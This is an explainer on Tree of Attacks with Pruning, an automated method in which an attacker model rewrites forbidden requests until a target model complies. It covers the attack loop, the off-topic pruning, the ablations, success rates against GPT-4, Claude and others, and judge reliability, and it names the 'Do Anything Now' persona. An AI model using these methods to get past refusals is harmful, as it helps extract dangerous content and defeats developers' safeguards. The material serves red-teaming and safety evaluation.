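# Tree of Attacks with Pruning: automated black-box jailbreaking of language models

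## What problem was TAP designed to solve?

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help or content its developer trained it to refuse. One language model, the attacker, writes a disguised version of a forbidden request, and TAP sends it to a second model, the target. A third model, the evaluator, checks whether the prompt still makes the same request and scores the target's reply. The attacker then rewrites the prompt, and the process repeats until a prompt succeeds or the search reaches its round limit. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier method called PAIR by adding branching (several rewrites of each prompt) and pruning (discarding the unpromising ones). TAP's main legitimate use is red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find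 its weaknesses before others do.

### How models learn to refuse, and why the training leaks

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection taken largely from the internet. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this collection contains a good deal of objectionable material. The model therefore also picks up harmful knowledge. Developers then train the model further to change how it responds. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the two techniques now in use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to malicious prompts, and the training rewards the safe ones.

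Neither technique reliably removes what the model already knows. Both make the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but a request that doesn't resemble them may still succeed. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why such requests work. One is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's learned goals of being capable and following instructions against its safety training. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered. They used both ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and found that both models were still vulnerable despite their developers' extensive red teaming.

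A jailbreak has to make the model answer the original request, not just stop it from refusing. Mehrotra and colleagues use the example of someone asking how to cut down a stop sign. If the target explains how, the prompt has jailbroken it. If the target declines, or explains how to *make* a stop sign, the prompt has failed. The second kind of failure matters a lot for automated methods, because a program that keeps rewording a request can easily end up asking a different question that the target answers willingly.

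### Why researchers automate the search

People found the first jailbreaks by hand, and hand-written attacks are still used in safety training. For early versions of GPT-4, OpenAI recruited experts from a range of fields to write prompts that exposed the model's failures. This work is expensive. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), who introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write that it requires creativity, manual curation of datasets and customised human feedback, and that it exposes the people doing it to large amounts of toxic text. PAIR, by comparison, took an average of 34 seconds and about three US cents to find a jailbreak for Vicuna, a small open model.

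Supply is a problem as well as price, because a developer who wants to train a model against attacks needs a great many varied ones. Wallace and colleagues explain that a model trained on a small collection of attacks quickly overfits to the patterns in it and stays vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, says that human testing exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't supply the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs. The announcement came out in July 2026, so there was still demand for automated attacks two and a half years after TAP appeared.

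Automation also makes tests easier to repeat. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may want to retest after every update, and rerunning a program is far easier than reassembling a team of experts.

### Three requirements, and what earlier methods lacked

TAP was designed to jailbreak language models without human involvement and with only black-box access to the target, meaning the ability to send prompts and read replies. It was also designed to produce readable prompts, so that a person can understand the request in a successful one.

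Most people have only black-box access to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, because the developers don't publish the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outside testers and attackers have the same access as ordinary users. A method that works with only this access therefore gives a more realistic picture of the threat than one that needs the weights.

Hand-written jailbreaks meet the second and third requirements but not the first. Fixed templates save some of the work, because someone writes a jailbreak once, often a role-playing scenario with a gap for the request, and others paste in their own requests. But a template can't adapt when a target refuses, and it is easy to spot. Chao and colleagues tried ten leading templates from a public collection and found that many invoked the same few named personas, such as "Do Anything Now", which a carefully designed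 filter could catch. On average, the templates worked for 56% of requests to Vicuna but only 3% of requests to GPT-4.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, is fully automated. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). It searches for a suffix that makes the target begin its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. The method looks for this repetition because a search that rewarded any agreeable opening could settle on a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless.

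GCG turns this aim into a number to minimise. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}$ for the desired opening, which is $H$ tokens long. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply in the desired way. Trying every possible change to the suffix would take far too long. GCG instead computes the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough estimate, for each position in the suffix, of which replacement tokens would help most. The estimate is only good enough for a shortlist. From the shortlist GCG draws a random batch of single-token swaps, runs the model on each one to measure the loss exactly, keeps the best and starts again.

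GCG needs the gradient, which can only be computed with white-box access to a model's weights. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against several open models and then tried it on closed ones, where it often worked, but this kind of transfer is unreliable. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. When Chao and colleagues later transferred suffixes from Vicuna to a newer GPT-4, 4% succeeded. GCG also requires a lot of computation. With the settings that Chao and colleagues used, 500 rounds of 512 candidates, it makes about 256,000 queries for each harmful request and takes nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

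GCG also fails the readability requirement, since its suffixes usually look like gibberish. This makes them hard to learn from and easy to spot. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's readable prompts only fell from 88% to 81%. (They had found the prompts on an undefended model and then replayed them against the filter, so neither method had a chance to adapt.)

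### PAIR: letting one model argue with another

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, appeared in October 2023 and was the first of these methods to come close to what TAP's authors were after. It takes its inspiration from social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information, and hands the job to a language model. The user supplies an objective, and the method then runs a loop:

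1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt meant to get the target to fulfil the objective.
2. The target replies. It sees only this one prompt and knows nothing of earlier attempts.
3. The judge, a separate model or classifier, reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they don't, the prompt, the reply and the score all go back to the attacker, which writes a new version.

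The loop stops at the first success or after a set number of steps. The attacker's context includes the whole conversation, so it can adapt its next prompt to how the target refused. With each new prompt, it must also write a short assessment of how to improve on the last one. When Chao and colleagues removed that instruction, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%, which suggests that the written reasoning helps somewhat but that most of PAIR's success doesn't depend on it.

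The judge's scoring has changed over time. The July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper uses a yes-or-no score, while TAP uses an existing ten-point scale on which only a ten counts as a jailbreak. The finer scale can guide a search before it succeeds because it allows failed attempts to be ranked.

PAIR can run any number of separate conversations, or streams, in parallel. With *N* streams of at most *K* steps each, it sends the target at most *N* × *K* queries. Chao and colleagues let streams run to twelve steps and found that most successes came on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. In streams longer than fifty steps, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. They therefore recommended thirty streams of three steps, or at most ninety queries, because starting a new stream after a few failed attempts works better than continuing to revise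 the old one.

### Where PAIR fell short

PAIR already had all three properties. TAP was designed to use queries more efficiently, and the TAP paper identifies two ways PAIR wasted them.

The first problem follows from the advice to run many short streams. Running thirty streams helps only if they try different things, and the TAP paper reports that many of the opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies. It suggests that this happens because every stream starts from the same conversation history, and a model asked the same question repeatedly gives similar answers. The 2024 revision of PAIR partly addresses this by giving the attacker one of three sets of instructions, based on role-playing, logical appeal or appeal to authority, but streams that use the same set still begin from the same text.

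The second problem is drift. According to the TAP paper, most of the prompts that PAIR's attacker wrote no longer asked for what the user wanted. The attacker softens a request so much to get it past the target that the original question disappears. PAIR still uses a query on such a prompt, although even a full answer would be useless.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes problems similar to PAIR's in automated red teaming generally, which tends either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that don't work. TAP uses branching to address the repetition and pruning to address the drift.

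### Who made TAP, and why they published it

Researchers at Yale University and Robust Intelligence, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, developed TAP together. The paper's seven authors, in alphabetical order, are Hyrum Anderson, Amin Karbasi, Paul Kassianik, Anay Mehrotra, Blaine Nelson, Yaron Singer and Manolis Zampetakis. The first version is dated 4 December 2023, less than two months after PAIR. The final version appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences. By then Cisco had completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence, according to a note dated 24 September 2024 in Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024).

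Robust Intelligence stood to gain commercially from the conclusion that a model's own training isn't enough protection. *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023), its announcement accompanying the paper, reported no obvious patch for the weakness and closed by inviting readers to ask about the company's AI Firewall, a product that checks what goes into and comes out of a model. This doesn't make the research wrong, and the method is public for others to test.

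The TAP paper acknowledges that the method lets people extract harmful content with fewer resources than before. It argues for full publication anyway, on the grounds that open research draws attention and money to the problem, and that developers can use the prompts TAP finds to train their models. The researchers released working code, which they said takes some technical knowledge to use, but only a handful of successful prompts. They also reported their findings to the organisations concerned. WIRED's *A New Trick Uses AI to Jailbreak AI Models* (2023) reported that the researchers had warned OpenAI and had not yet heard back, while an OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine the company was "grateful" to them for sharing the results.

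## How does TAP search, and what does each part contribute?

TAP builds a tree of prompts, starting from the original request. Each prompt carries a record of the attempts that led to it. Three settings control the size of the search. The branching factor *b* is the number of rewrites each prompt gets, the width *w* is the maximum number of prompts kept after each round, and the depth *d* is the maximum number of rounds.

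### One round of the search

Mehrotra and colleagues define the evaluator's two jobs as functions. Off-Topic(*P*, *G*) compares a candidate prompt *P* with the goal *G*. It equals 1 if the prompt no longer asks for what the goal asks for, and 0 if it still does. Judge(*G*, *R*) compares the goal with the target's reply *R* and measures how far the reply satisfies it, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer. In practice the evaluator scores replies from 1 to 10. TAP is looking for a prompt that solves

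$$\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q(P;\,T)}\big[\text{Judge}(G,R)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Off-Topic}(P,G)=0,$$

where $q(P;T)$ is the distribution of replies that target *T* gives to *P*, and *P* must also be meaningful text. Each round has four steps:

1. For every prompt that survived the last round, the attacker reads its history, writes a short assessment of what to change, and then writes a new prompt. It does this *b* times from the same history.
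2. The evaluator applies Off-Topic to each new prompt, and TAP deletes the ones that have drifted. The target never sees them.
3. TAP sends each remaining prompt to the target, and the evaluator scores the reply. If any reply gets a 10, TAP returns the prompt that produced it and stops.
4. Otherwise TAP adds each prompt, reply and score to the history of its branch. It keeps the *w* prompts with the highest scores, breaking ties arbitrarily, and starts the next round.

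Suppose the goal is the earlier one, cutting down a stop sign, and the attacker writes four versions of the prompt. One is now about how factories make stop signs, so the evaluator marks it off topic and TAP deletes it. TAP sends the other three to the target, which refuses two and gives a vague partial answer to the third. Their scores might be 1, 1 and 4. TAP keeps all three because the width is 10, and in the next round the attacker writes four new versions of each.

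The attacker works from fixed instructions that give it a role and an objective, explain the scoring, set its output format and include worked examples. Two branches can have entirely different histories, so the search can pursue several approaches at once.

PAIR is a special case of this algorithm. With *b* = 1 and Off-Topic fixed at 0, the tree is a single chain, and step 4 never discards anything. PAIR's parallel streams are separate runs of the algorithm. The testing tool garak implements PAIR by running its TAP code with PAIR's settings.

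### What TAP takes from Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues had already shown in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) that a language model can solve some problems far better by searching a tree of partial solutions. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution takes three equations. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then use 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step the model proposed several next equations and rated how likely each was to lead to 24, and the search kept the best five. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 45% when the search kept only the best option at each step and 4% when the model wrote out its reasoning in one pass.

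Mehrotra and colleagues use the same kind of search, which finishes one level of the tree before starting the next, but say that the framework doesn't apply directly to jailbreaking. It needs a problem that can be broken into intermediate steps, and there is no obvious way to do that for a jailbreak. Every node in TAP's tree is a complete prompt that might succeed, rather than a step in a known sequence, and deeper prompts have been revised more times.

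The two methods also evaluate their nodes differently. In the Game of 24, the model has to predict whether a partial solution can still work, whereas TAP can try each prompt on the target and score the response. This gives better evidence but uses a query, so the off-topic check helps by removing some of the hopeless prompts first.

### How many queries a search sends

Mehrotra and colleagues set the branching factor to 4, the width to 10 and the depth to 10. If nothing is off topic and nothing succeeds, the first round sends 4 queries. All four prompts survive, so the second round sends 16. TAP keeps ten of those, and each of the remaining eight rounds sends 40. The total is

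$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b\cdot\min(b^{i},w) = 4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340.$$

The paper also gives a looser limit of *w* × *b* × *d* = 400, calculated as if every round started with ten prompts.

On average, TAP sent far fewer queries, such as 22.5 per request against GPT-4-Turbo. This is mainly because the search stops as soon as it succeeds, and a search that succeeds in the second round has sent at most 20 queries. The filter also greatly reduces the number of queries. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that about half the prompts in each round were off topic, and removing a prompt early also removes all the later prompts that would have been developed from it. If exactly half are removed each time, TAP sends 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries in the first four rounds and 20 in each of the last six, for a total of 150. The researchers say that this much pruning brings TAP's maximum close to PAIR's, but in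 their experiments PAIR could send only 60 queries, so a long TAP search could still send considerably more.

Early stopping and the filter only partly explain the averages. Against Meta's Llama-2, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests, so almost every search should have run to the end, yet the average was only 66.4 queries. The version without the filter, described below, failed on 28% of requests. If each of those failures had used all 340 queries, they alone would have brought the average to 95, but it was 55.4. Some failed searches must have sent fewer prompts than the formula allows, possibly because the attacker, Vicuna-13B, didn't always produce a usable rewrite.

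These figures count only queries to the target. Each new prompt also takes a call to the attacker and a call to the evaluator, plus another evaluator call if the prompt reaches the target. So the filter reduces queries to the target but adds calls to the evaluator. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, a search cost less than three US dollars per request against most of the targets tested.

### What branching and pruning each add

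Mehrotra and colleagues measured what branching and pruning each contribute by removing them one at a time and attacking GPT-4-Turbo with the same 50 harmful requests. The version without branching sends fewer queries per run, so they ran it 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run worked. The last row shows PAIR, which has neither branching nor pruning, for comparison.

| Method | Branching factor | Off-topic filter | Success rate | Average queries |
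|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 4 | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without the filter | 4 | No | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching, 40 runs | 1 | Yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 1 | No | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching raised the success rate more than the filter did. A single chain with the filter did only slightly better than PAIR, while branching without the filter reached 72%. The filter's clearest benefit was reducing the number of queries, which more than doubled on average without it.

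Removing the filter also lowered the success rate, even though the search then tries more prompts. Only ten prompts survive each round, and without the filter some of those places go to prompts that have drifted off topic. If the target refuses every on-topic prompt, they all get the lowest score, so an off-topic prompt only has to tie with them to have a chance of surviving. If it survives, it produces four more prompts in the next round, which also compete for places.

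Drift also tends to continue once it starts. One could argue for leaving off-topic prompts in the history so that the attacker learns to avoid them. Mehrotra and colleagues found the opposite. If $P_{i-1}$ is one prompt and $P_i$ is the next, then

$$\Pr[P_i \text{ off topic} \mid P_{i-1} \text{ off topic}] > \Pr[P_i \text{ off topic} \mid P_{i-1} \text{ on topic}],$$

and the first probability was up to 50% higher. The filter therefore prevents later mistakes as well as removing the current one.

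The test used only 50 requests, so the gap between 84% and 72% is six requests and could be partly due to chance. The gap between 84% and 48% is harder to attribute to chance, but that comparison has a different problem. The version without branching failed on 52% of requests, and it used all 40 runs on each of those. Because it averaged 33.1 queries across all requests, the failed ones can't have averaged more than about 64, which is fewer than two per run, even though each run was allowed ten rounds. The most likely explanation is that most chains ended as soon as the filter removed their only prompt. With four rewrites, a branch ends only if all four drift. Branching may therefore help partly by protecting against the filter, and the experiment doesn't show how well a long, uninterrupted chain would have done.

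### Why the evaluator matters so much

Changing the evaluator had a larger effect than removing either addition. Mehrotra and colleagues attacked GPT-4-Turbo again, replacing the GPT-4 evaluator with each of three cheaper options. The first was GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same instructions. The second was Llama Guard, a small model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The third was a simple program that counted any reply as a jailbreak unless it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as an apology. GPT-4 judged the final results in every case.

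| Evaluator | Off-topic filter | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| Llama Guard | No | 26% | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | 4% | 4.4 |
| Refusal-phrase check | No | 4% | 5.6 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and the phrase check failed as evaluators because they accepted replies that didn't meet the goal, and TAP stops at the first reply its evaluator accepts. The averages of 4.4 and 5.6 queries suggest that many searches ended in the first round or soon after. In the stop-sign example, the phrase check would count an explanation of how factories make the signs as a success because it contains no apology.

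An evaluator can do fairly well on a fixed test and still be too unreliable to guide a search. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. A similar phrase check agreed with the experts 80% of the time, but it accepted 23% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks. In a search, every failed reply is another chance to make that mistake. If each failed reply has probability $f$ of being accepted, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false acceptance in $n$ failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^n$. For $f$ = 0.2 and $n$ = 10, that is 89%.

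With Llama Guard as the judge, TAP averaged 78.7 queries, so its searches usually didn't stop in the first few rounds, and Mehrotra and colleagues don't blame false successes for the result. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, and a search guided by such a judge can miss a prompt that works. TAP also showed Llama Guard only the target's reply, without the request, so it could tell whether the text was unsafe but not whether it answered the question.

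Of the cheaper evaluators, only GPT-3.5-Turbo could check for off-topic prompts, so Llama Guard and the phrase check are best compared with GPT-4 without the off-topic filter, which scored 72%. Most of the fall to 26% or 4% therefore comes from differences in judging. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it graded the final results, so any mistake it made during the search could count as a success.

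How finely GPT-4 scored the prompts, on the other hand, hardly mattered. When it gave only a yes-or-no score, TAP succeeded on 86% of requests with an average of 23.4 queries. This is surprising because every prompt that reaches step 4 has failed, so with a yes-or-no score they all tie and TAP keeps an arbitrary ten. At least against GPT-4-Turbo, ranking the failures seems to have added little. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar tree, with four branches and an off-topic check, to train an attacker that holds conversations over several turns. When too many branches remain, the method chooses which to keep at random instead of ranking them.

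### The attacker's part

Mehrotra and colleagues also tried giving the attacker simpler instructions, without the detailed examples. TAP then succeeded on 82% of requests, one request fewer than before, but its average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0. The simpler instructions also left out the written assessment, so either change may explain the extra queries. Even with these instructions, TAP beat PAIR, which had the detailed version.

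The choice of attacker model can matter much more. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) tested TAP against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B using five different attackers, with the same evaluator and search settings. The success rate ranged from 41% with IBM's very small Granite 4.0 H Tiny to 94% with Kimi K2.5, a much larger model. Larger attackers didn't always do better, though. The 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 reached 89%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached only 58%. When the attackers were given descriptions and examples of a wider range of tactics, Llama 3.3 gained about 35 percentage points and Granite 3.3 gained 7. Better instructions may therefore help most when an attacker is capable but keeps trying the same few approaches.

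## How often did TAP succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

TAP found jailbreaks for at least three-quarters of the harmful requests on seven of the nine models tested. Mehrotra and colleagues used the same 50 requests, in 32 categories, that Chao and colleagues had selected from AdvBench to test PAIR. Zou and colleagues had released AdvBench with GCG. Vicuna-13B was the attacker for both TAP and PAIR, and GPT-4 was both the evaluator and the final judge. The table shows the average number of queries per request, including failed searches.

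| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 | 98% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 | – |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 | – |
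| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 | – |

These are historical results. The newest target, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine.

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on every target, and on six of them it also used fewer queries. The clearest exception on queries was Claude 3 Opus, where TAP had a large lead in success rate but sent more than twice as many queries as PAIR. PAIR had to stop at 60 queries, so the result doesn't show how it would have done with the same budget.

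TAP failed to jailbreak Llama-2 on almost every request. GCG, which could run only on the two models with public weights, succeeded against Llama-2 on 54% of the same requests. A low TAP success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak by other means.

### What 50 requests can show

With only 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, and a different 50 could have given a noticeably different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate this uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, it is

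$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. TAP's 42 successes in 50 against GPT-4-Turbo give an interval of roughly 71% to 92%. PAIR's 22 successes give 31% to 58%. The intervals don't overlap, so the luck of the draw is an unlikely explanation for TAP's lead on that model.

Results on a second set of requests support this. After finishing their other experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues had an uncensored open model write variations on the AdvBench requests and kept 123 that fitted the original categories. The set didn't exist while they were designing TAP, so they couldn't have tuned the method to it. TAP succeeded on 89% of the new requests against GPT-4 and 85% against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 60% and 52% for PAIR. The interval for TAP on GPT-4-Turbo narrows to about 78% to 91%. TAP's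 success rate against Llama-2 was again low, at 6%. The researchers couldn't afford to include GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. The new requests are variations on the old ones, so these results are weak evidence of how TAP would do on other kinds of harm.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts an attack gets. TAP succeeds on a request if any one of the prompts it tries works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this way of counting can raise the success rate by itself. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama-2-Chat-7B with no jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each at a setting that made the replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Many of the requests were mild (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the figure isn't comparable with TAP's 4% on the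 same model, but it shows why a new attack should have to do better than simply repeating the request.

TAP's results don't come from sending the same prompt repeatedly until the target happens to comply, because the researchers set the targets to give the same reply to the same prompt wherever they could. PAIR is also scored as successful if any of its attempts works, so the comparison is fair apart from PAIR's smaller budget. The experiments lack a simpler baseline, such as sending a similar number of rewordings written without feedback from the target.

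### Do the prompts work on other models?

Attackers can also reuse a successful prompt on a different model. Mehrotra and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo and sent them to the other targets. The table shows the results for four of those targets.

| Prompts found by | Found on | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Llama-2-Chat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
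| TAP | GPT-4-Turbo | 34 of 42 | 31 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| TAP | Vicuna-13B | 20 of 49 | 27 of 49 | 4 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| PAIR | GPT-4-Turbo | 18 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

TAP's prompts transferred to other models at about the same rate as PAIR's, although TAP had more of them. PAIR's prompts did better on Claude 3 Opus. The researchers suggest that PAIR may succeed only on easier requests, which would work on almost any model. Prompts found on Vicuna, the weakest of the three source models, transferred less well, so developing prompts on a free open model would have been a poor substitute for access to the real target.

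The true transfer rates may be lower than reported because the scoring was generous. GPT-4's verdicts varied somewhat between calls, so the researchers had it judge each transferred prompt ten times and counted a success if any verdict was positive. This makes it less likely that a real jailbreak is missed, but it also gives GPT-4 ten chances to mistake a failed attempt for a success.

### Adding a guardrail

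The researchers also protected each target with Llama Guard, this time as a guardrail. This separate model read each prompt and reply together and substituted a refusal for any reply it classified as unsafe. The arrows show the change from the unprotected target to the protected one.

| Target | TAP success | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% → 100% | 94% → 72% | 14.7 → 11.2 |
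| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% → 0% | 0% → 4% | 60.0 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% → 84% | 60% → 39% | 39.6 → 14.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% → 80% | 44% → 22% | 47.1 → 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% → 96% | 78% → 76% | 40.3 → 40.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% → 78% | 86% → 48% | 27.6 → 12.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% → 90% | 81% → 68% | 11.3 → 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% → 44% | 24% → 48% | 55.0 → 50.8 |

Llama Guard made little difference to TAP's success rate on most targets, which fits its poor record as a judge. But TAP sometimes needed more queries, with the average on GPT-4o rising from 16.2 to 50.0.

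Some success rates rose when the guardrail was added. PAIR's rate on Claude 3 Opus went from 24% to 48%, and TAP's rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 76% to 84%. A filter that can only turn answers into refusals shouldn't make a model easier to jailbreak, so the most likely explanation is variation between runs. Mehrotra and colleagues say that randomness in the attacker, or changes to the target and evaluator over time, may explain why their PAIR results differ from those in the PAIR paper, and the same could have happened here. If two runs of one method can differ by 24 points, comparing two methods on a single run of each is unreliable.

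PAIR also seems to have had a much smaller query budget in most of the guardrail tests, which would exaggerate TAP's advantage. Against Llama-2 without a guardrail, PAIR failed every time and used its full 60 queries. With the guardrail, it failed on 96% of requests but averaged only 15.7 queries, so the failed searches can't have averaged more than about 16. PAIR's query counts stayed well above 15 and close to those in the tests without a guardrail only on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. TAP's success rate was 20 points higher than PAIR's on GPT-4o and 4 points lower on Claude 3 Opus.

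### GPT-4 as both guide and judge

GPT-4 both guided the searches and judged which attacks succeeded. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) criticise PAIR and TAP for this, because an attack can overfit to the judge that scores it.

To check GPT-4's verdicts, the TAP researchers labelled the replies themselves, following guidelines from *Jailbroken*. They hid which method had produced each reply. Both methods used the same attacker model, so the style of the prompts probably revealed little about which method was used.

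| Target | TAP, human labels | PAIR, human labels | TAP's lead, human labels | TAP's lead, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 84% | 82% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80% | 68% | 12 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 60% | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 58% | 18 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 62% | 26 | 16 |
| PaLM-2 | 70% | 62% | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 62% | 14 | 15 |
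| Claude 3 Opus | 42% | 22% | 20 | 36 |

TAP still led on all nine targets, but its average lead fell from about 20 points to 13. The lead grew only on GPT-4o. On GPT-4-Turbo it fell by more than half, because GPT-4's judgments had overstated TAP's success rate by 8 points and understated PAIR's by 14. Taken alone, some of the smaller leads could be due to chance. With 50 requests per method, a rough 95% interval for the 14-point lead on GPT-4 runs from about −4 to 32 points. TAP's consistent lead across all nine targets is stronger evidence in its favor than any single gap.

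The researchers report that GPT-4 had a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of zero. In other words, it wrongly accepted 13% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks and never missed a real one. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors should do to a success rate when the judge sees one reply per request. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the expected observed rate is

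$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge accepts and FPR is its false-positive rate. With no false negatives, TPR is 1, and the observed rate can't be expected to fall below the true one. Yet GPT-4 gave PAIR 44% on GPT-4-Turbo where the human labels gave 58%. The formula predicts about 63%. GPT-4's rates were also too low for both methods on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

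If both counts cover the same replies, GPT-4 missed at least 7 of PAIR's 29 successes on GPT-4-Turbo, so its false-negative rate there can't have been zero. The researchers may have measured the error rates on a different sample, or applied a looser standard than GPT-4's, which required a score of ten out of ten. Either way, the reported error rates can't be used to correct the results.

TAP's result on GPT-4 departs from the formula in the other direction. From the human-judged success rate of 74%, the formula predicts 77%, but the rate with GPT-4 as judge was 90%. Here, false acceptances probably built up over repeated attempts. The two judgments differed most on PaLM-2, with 49 successes according to GPT-4 and only 35 according to the researchers.

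The size and direction of the error therefore varied with both the target and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such variation can distort comparisons even when a judge's overall accuracy stays the same. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The human labels are better evidence of TAP's performance, although they come from its inventors.

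### An independent test

Mazeika and colleagues provided an outside check in February 2024 with HarmBench, a benchmark that includes 400 text requests. Of these, 200 are standard requests like those in AdvBench, 100 come with background material, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. After an attack produces its prompts, HarmBench runs them on the target and scores the replies with a separate classifier. This classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for the GPT-4 judge that TAP had borrowed from PAIR.

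| Target | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 36.4% | 33.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Average of all models tested | 45.2% | 40.7% |

TAP still did better than PAIR on average, but by less than five points. PAIR did slightly better on all three Claude models in the comparison, and the two methods tied on Llama-2-Chat-7B, where GCG reached 32.5%. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) also found TAP the strongest overall of the attack methods it compared on 50 HarmBench requests.

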